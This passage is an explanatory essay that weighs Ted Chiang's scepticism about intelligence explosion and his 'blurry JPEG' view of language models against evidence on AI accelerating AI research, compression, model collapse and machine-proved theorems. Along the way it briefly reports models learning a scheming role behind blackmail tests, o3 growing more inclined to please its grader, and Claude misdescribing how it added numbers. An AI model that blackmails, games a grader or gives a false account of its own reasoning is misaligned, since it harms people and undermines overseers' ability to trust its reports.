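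Chiang partly anticipates this. He allows that AI programs might "possibly" take the place of people, and asks how many would be needed. Only one person in several thousand gets a doctorate in physics, so he thinks it might take several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one at that level, and close to eight billion to match the innovation of the whole human race.

That calculation leaves out copying. Human societies need large populations to find rare talent because they can't duplicate a physicist. Once a company has one program with a physicist's ability, it can run as many copies as it can afford. As Yudkowsky describes, the economist Robin Hanson had based a forecast on this idea, in which an economy of copied software minds doubles in size every year or month. A worry about variety remains from Chiang's argument, since a million copies of one researcher may all miss the same thing.

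The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter for a book on Chiang's philosophy, adds that the chain-reaction argument is a slippery slope argument, which works only if every step leads to the next. Each new AI would need better social and practical skills as well as better programming skills, and would depend on mines, power grids and software that people maintain. This is a sound objection to any story in which programming skill alone brings world domination. But self-improvement would worry the AI-risk community even if it stopped some way past human ability.

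### The case from 2013

The community had made its case years before Chiang's essay. Yudkowsky wrote his 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI also answered an earlier sceptic, the AI researcher François Chollet, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Yudkowsky thinks the key issue is how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. As long as each neutron led on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction levelled off. When Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out far enough to bring the average to 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that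 minds behave like uranium, but he uses the reactor to separate three possibilities:

- **Fizzle.** Each improvement makes the next much harder to find. Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and progress peters out.
- **Combustion.** AI speeds up economic growth, but no single AI matters much beside the rest of the world. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion.** An AI improves its own code, or rents or steals more computers, and each gain quickly brings a larger one.

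Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion, partly from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so, he reasons, better brains can't have become drastically harder to evolve. He also notes that the people who developed everything from farming to computers couldn't use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, and concludes that the most powerful form of self-improvement is still untried. Chiang starts from the same fact, that brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, but concludes that self-improvement is something civilisations do.

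They also disagree about how much the number of minds matters. Chiang wants as many minds as possible, whereas Yudkowsky expects bigger or faster minds to help more than additional ones, and better-designed minds to help most. He argues that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work, but admits that some of his reasoning involves "considerable handwaving".

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5. The intervals add up to 36 months, by which time the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this literally, since physical limits would intervene, but he thinks that faster researchers must speed up research to some extent. They would still have to wait for factories and experiments,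 which faster thinking wouldn't speed up.

### What the dispute turns on

A simple growth rule shows how much depends on the size of these returns. Let *I* be a system's intelligence and *t* the time, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^k

The left side is the speed at which intelligence grows. The exponent *k*, which is a different quantity from Fermi's average, determines how much being more intelligent speeds up further improvement. If *k* is 0.5, a system four times as intelligent improves twice as fast. If *k* is 1, it improves four times as fast, and if *k* is 2, sixteen times as fast. Every system in the table starts at *I* = 1.

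| Value of k | Intelligence at t = 10 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | Steady growth; intelligence doesn't help |
| 0.5 | 36 | Growth speeds up, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | about 22,000 | Each doubling takes the same time |
| 2 | none | Intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last case the rule would have to fail before *t* = 1. But a process that followed the rule even part of the way would look like an explosion.

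Growth can also be slower than in any of the cases in which intelligence helps. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) supposes that the speed of improvement follows the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow like *T* log *T* over time *T*, barely faster than a straight line, so the system would keep improving itself forever without an explosion. A system that started at 2 would reach only about 23.5 at *T* = 10. It can't start at 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and it would never improve.

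The post's evidence comes from chess. For more than thirty years, computing power and the efficiency of chess programs both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a straight line. The author finds it plausible that designing machines has similarly diminishing returns, but says we can't know for sure.

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A straight line in Elo is therefore an exponential curve in the odds. The choice of scale also matters for intelligence, which has no natural unit. Even the case of *k* = 1 becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

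In 2021 neither side had measured *k*. Chiang thought that believers should give better reasons, and Yudkowsky had called the size of the returns an open problem. Each could offer only a comparison, Chiang with compilers and Yudkowsky with hominids, and nobody could show that AI research would resemble one more than the other.

### AI that helps to build AI

Some of this can now be checked against what happens in laboratories. There are three separate claims: that AI helps people build better AI, that AI can build better AI without people, and that this process leads to runaway improvement.

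AI plainly helps with AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

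Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion on LessWrong, discussed why faster coding can fail to speed up progress by the same amount. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double the speed of a team that spent half its time on other things.

One of Anthropic's tests is directly relevant to Chiang's compiler example. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. The figures depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. But Claude was finding new ways to write the program,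 which Chiang left to a human in his example.

### Without people?

The evidence is more mixed. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

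Choosing what to do next still seems to be harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and prompted various models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

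In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That leaves most of the work with people. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the industry must avoid self-improvement without human oversight because it is still so uncertain about alignment.

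### Does it run away?

The closest thing to a measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

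METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Nobody knows how much intelligence a point represents, so even perfectly linear growth in scores would not rule out exponential growth in ability.

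Many in the AI-risk community found METR's report alarming. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

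A runaway process depends on the acceleration compounding, and a doubling of speed can't show that it does. In the growth model, improvement speeds up whenever *k* is above zero. With *k* at 0.5, a system also improves twice as fast once it is four times as intelligent, but its intelligence never explodes. To estimate *k*, researchers would need to measure the speed of improvement at several levels of ability, on a scale they trusted, and separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. Anthropic has already met one bottleneck, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The runaway process is therefore still a conjecture, but a far more serious one than when Chiang had only compilers to compare it with.

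### Is an AI laboratory a civilisation?

Chiang's picture fits such a laboratory better than Good's does. Many people and many copies of Claude, rather than a single machine redesigning itself, build on one another's work and on decades of published research, using chips that other companies make. De Vries expected roughly this too.

This picture still doesn't support the essay's claim that computers won't make themselves smarter. Chiang wrote that hardware and software can't generate a technological explosion by themselves and that "you need people to do that". At Anthropic, computers write most of the code and lead about a quarter of the research into making computers smarter. People are still necessary, but if their share keeps shrinking, the laboratory will come to resemble the exception Chiang allowed, in which AI programs replace the humans. He set this aside in 2021 because we were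 "a long way off" from one human-equivalent AI and because billions of them would probably cost too much. Neither reason is very reassuring now that a team of agents can outdo two researchers on a safety problem for $18,000.

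## 2023 to 2026: is a language model a blurred copy of the Web?

In February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chiang compared it to a faulty photocopier. His comparison is the best-known argument for expecting little from programs that first learned by predicting text.

The photocopier was a real Xerox machine. In 2013, workers at a German construction company used it to copy the floor plan of a house whose three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three labels read 14.13. Modern copiers scan the page and compress the image to save space. With lossy compression, unlike lossless compression, a computer can restore the original only approximately. The Xerox machine used a lossy format that stores a single copy of regions that look alike, and it stored one copy for all three labels. The error was easier to miss because the labels were sharp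 rather than blurred.

Chiang asks his readers to imagine that they are about to lose the Internet and have a server with room for one per cent of the Web's text. They could write a program that stores statistical regularities instead of the words, and add an interface that answers questions with the gist of what is stored. He thinks ChatGPT is roughly such a program. In his view, its "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that chatbots produce, are compression artifacts like the room labels. A program that has discarded 99 per cent of the original text has to make things up to fill the gaps, and its fluent grammar hides where the gaps were.

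This is a very good account of why these errors are so hard to spot. Chiang also uses it to explain why ChatGPT seems to understand things. A student shows that she understands a textbook by putting it in her own words, not by reciting it. ChatGPT can't quote exactly, so it paraphrases, and we assume that it understands too.

Chiang himself raises the best objection to his comparison. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter offers a cash prize for losslessly compressing a one-gigabyte snapshot of Wikipedia, because he believes that the way to compress text furthest is to understand it. For example, the shortest version of a file containing a million sums is probably a calculator program. Chiang accepts this reasoning but denies that language models have reached that understanding. GPT-3, from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, could nearly always add or subtract two-digit numbers, but it was right only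 ten per cent of the time with five-digit numbers. It seemed not to carry the 1, although many web pages explain how. Chiang suspects that its grasp of economics was just as superficial.

So his case depends on what models can do. He said the analogy would no longer apply if models began producing "output that's as good as their input", so that companies could train new models on it.

### Why prediction is compression

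The link between language models and compression is exact. Under an ideal code, an event to which you gave probability *p* takes −log₂(*p*) bits to record. A text is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its total cost is

−log₂(p₁) − log₂(p₂) − log₂(p₃) − …

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in all. A model with no idea what was coming, which spread its bets evenly over 65,536 possible tokens, would need 16 bits for each and 48 in all. When developers train a language model to predict text, they adjust its settings to make this total as small as possible. Learning to predict and learning to compress are therefore the same task.

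Chiang's file of sums shows how knowing arithmetic helps a model compress text. Suppose the questions are already known and only the answers need storing, a million of them with four digits each. If a model can only guess, each digit takes about 3.32 bits to store, and the whole file takes about 1.66 megabytes. A model that always got the last digit right and guessed the others would need about 1.25 megabytes. A calculator program would need almost no space. Training therefore favors any gain in a model's knowledge of arithmetic, but it isn't guaranteed to produce a model that calculates the answers as the program does.

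In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind turned a language model into a file compressor. They took Chinchilla, which has 70 billion adjustable settings, and added a coder, a procedure that converts probabilities into bits. The coder records each next piece of text, using fewer bits the more probable the model rated it. Anyone with the same model can decode the bits and recover the text letter for letter, so the compression is lossless. It shrank Hutter's gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. The best prize entry that Chiang mentions had reached 11.5%.

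The prize rules, however, count the program that unpacks the file, and Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes. With the model included, the "compressed" Wikipedia is 140 times larger than the original. But Chinchilla is only a few per cent of the size of the several terabytes of text it was trained on, which is close to the ratio for Chiang's imaginary server.

A chatbot has no coder to correct it, since the model continues the text on its own, and Chiang is right to call that lossy. But another of DeepMind's results is hard to reconcile with the idea of a blurred copy. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, which were designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. A blurred copy of one picture doesn't help compress a different one, so Chinchilla must have learned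 something about finding patterns in general, as well as the contents of its training text.

### Orange juice and simulators

Many specialists accepted that language models compress, but disagreed about the conclusions Chiang drew from it. Even Better Programming's *ChatGPT is not just lossy compression* grants a deep connection between compressing data and estimating its probability. The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho sided with Chiang on the main point. Cho's *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other* treats both as ways of replacing a true distribution, of images or of text, with a simpler one that resembles it. The match is never perfect, so some things that never appeared in the original become probable. This is a defect in a JPEG, but in a language model it can also produce a good new sentence, and Cho regards it as central to generalization, the ability to handle cases that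 were not in the training data. On this view, invention and fabrication have the same source, and the interesting question is why so many of the new sentences that language models produce are good.

Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, proposed frozen orange juice instead. The manufacturer removes the water, and the customer adds different water later. There are many ways to write a good Wikipedia article on a subject, and the existing one is more or less a random choice among them. ChatGPT doesn't need to recover that article, only to produce another good one. Fortnow puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length *K*(*x*) of the shortest program that outputs a text *x*. One can split the description of *x* into a program *p* that describes a whole set of *m* suitable articles and a number that picks *x* out of the set:

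|p| + log m ≈ K(x)

In Fortnow's analogy, the program *p* is the concentrate and the number is the water. No algorithm can always find the ideal *p*, so Fortnow expects systems like ChatGPT to keep making some mistakes.

This is a better description of what people want from a chatbot, but it doesn't resolve the problem in Chiang's photocopier example. A program that models only what floor plans are usually like would treat a room's area like the water, as detail it can replace, because one number is about as plausible as another. If it generates a new number, the label will be wrong. One of Fortnow's readers defended Chiang in a similar way, arguing that the "original picture" in the analogy was always the knowledge in the text, not its exact words.

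The AI-risk community already had its own analogy. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared a language model to a law of physics. The law determines how a scene develops, whatever the scene contains, and the model can likewise continue a text about any character. Janus calls these characters "simulacra" to distinguish them from the model that produces them. Janus also asks what a model would have to learn if its predictions kept improving without limit. Being able to solve a physics problem helps in predicting the end of its worked solution, and being able to plan helps in predicting what a planner will do next. By the same reasoning, a perfect predictor of human writing would need every skill that people use in writing.

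That argument describes a limit that janus admits real training may never reach. It extends Hutter's argument from arithmetic to everything else. It matters to the debate about risk because, if it is right, a model could be dangerous without having any goal of its own. janus maintains that a good enough predictor can simulate an agent with any goal, and can just as readily simulate one with the opposite goal. This fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests, which is that Claude learned the role of a scheming AI from stories. It fits finished models less well, because companies now add a great deal of reinforcement learning after the prediction stage, and o3 became more inclined to please its grader as that training went on.

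### Carrying the 1

Leading models no longer fail at five-digit sums, and they can run a calculator if they need one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

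The path for the last digit was a reusable piece of arithmetic that also became active in other contexts, such as working out the year in which a journal published a given volume. The model's method was neither memorization nor the schoolbook one. Hutter's reasoning would lead one to expect reusable arithmetic of this kind, since knowing the last digit already saves a quarter of the bits.

However, when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which is how textbooks explain addition but not what Claude had done. Chiang's picture of a program paraphrasing the Web fits that explanation very well, but it doesn't fit the way Claude actually added the numbers.

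### Copies of copies

Chiang also predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep text written by ChatGPT or other language models out of the training data for GPT-4. He thought that doing so would unintentionally confirm the analogy, because a JPEG gets worse each time it is resaved.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found the decay Chiang had in mind. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Rare things disappear first. If a phrase turns up once in a thousand sentences, a sample of a thousand sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample will never use it.

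In the main experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, which is closer to what happens on the Web, and the collapse did not occur. They also showed, in a simple mathematical model, that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulates.

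Companies have also used synthetic data, text produced by one AI model and used to train another, to improve their models. It made up about 40% of the training text for Microsoft's phi-4, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o had written much of it, yet phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on some tests of science and mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had its model attempt problems many times, kept about 600,000 solutions that passed a check, and trained on those.

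The photocopier lacks this check. DeepSeek's method is more like having a surveyor measure the rooms and throw away every copy with a wrong label. The surveyor adds information that was not in the copies, so the next generation can be better than the last. People sometimes provide a similar check without meaning to. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes how a chatbot might come up with a good way to explain a formula. People who find the explanation helpful repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model learns it from them.

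In June 2026, Shevlin credited Chiang with foreseeing the flood of low-quality AI text but listed the prediction about training data as his most notable failure. That is a little harsh, because Chiang's prediction was only about GPT-4, and he added that models might one day write well enough to train their successors, though he suspected this would take "a major breakthrough". Even for GPT-4, the prediction is hard to judge, because OpenAI finished the main training in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and has never published a list of the training data. But its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 write examples of hallucinations and corrected versions, which it then used in training the model to hallucinate less. So within weeks of Chiang's essay, OpenAI was already using a model's output to improve the model on a small scale.

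Chiang wrote that his analogy would no longer be applicable once models produced text that improved their successors, and they now do. Whether checked synthetic data counts as the breakthrough he had in mind is a matter of taste, and his test doesn't depend on it.

### New theorems and wrong answers to voters

Chiang ended the 2023 essay by asking how much use a blurry JPEG is "when you still have the original". AI has since produced some results that had no original on the Web, including the disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts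 the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was a much more important problem. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even if Claude was recombining ideas it had read, most mathematicians do the same. Shevlin's complaint seems fair here, since anyone who took the JPEG comparison too seriously in 2023 would have struggled to predict this proof.

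But mathematics is unusually easy to check, and chatbots are still blurry on subjects where nothing checks their answers first. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) put the rate at one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

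Some of these answers were out of date rather than distorted by compression, but the effect on the voter is much the same. A wrong deadline looks exactly like a right one, and voters can only find out by checking with the election office, as the builders had to check their floor plan. In 2023 Chiang said it wasn't clear whether anyone could remove this kind of blurriness while keeping the harmless kind, and he expected an answer in the near future. Nearly four years later, the same company's model can still misinform people about how to vote, even though it can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

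### "Sentence continuation"

Chiang returned to language models in *The Atlantic* in June 2026, this time to argue that they are not conscious. Whether they are conscious hardly affects the risk of catastrophe, since a model that sends a blackmail email does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. Chiang calls conversations with chatbots disguised "sentence continuation", and says that a model faced with a moral dilemma can only rephrase moral reasoning from its training data. He argues that real moral reasoning needs emotions, and that emotions need a body. No conversation could persuade him that a model is conscious, just as no video could persuade him that an astronaut had reached Alpha Centauri when nobody had yet landed on Mars. He would first want to see artificial agents with real or virtual bodies that could survive as well as a lizard, then cope with new situations as well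 as a mouse, and so on through wolves and chimpanzees. Chiang and janus both regard the chatbot as a fictional character. Chiang is unimpressed for that reason, whereas janus asks what a model must have learned to play so many characters so well.

The three replies dispute Chiang's certainty, but none asserts that current models are conscious. Shevlin thinks it unlikely, Bentham's Bulldog guesses the same, and Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, says we just don't know. Shevlin points out that a baby is also a collection of particles and a mass of cells, and that neither description rules out the others. Likewise, "sentence continuation" could accurately describe what a model does without settling whether the model has any experience. Wiblin has the most effective answer to the astronaut comparison. We can dismiss the video because we understand space travel well enough to know that the journey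 hasn't happened, but nobody understands how experience arises. Bentham's Bulldog argues that Chiang's theory implies chatbots would give bad moral advice, when in practice they often give good advice. This is less convincing, because a skilled paraphrase of good moral reasoning would also be good advice.
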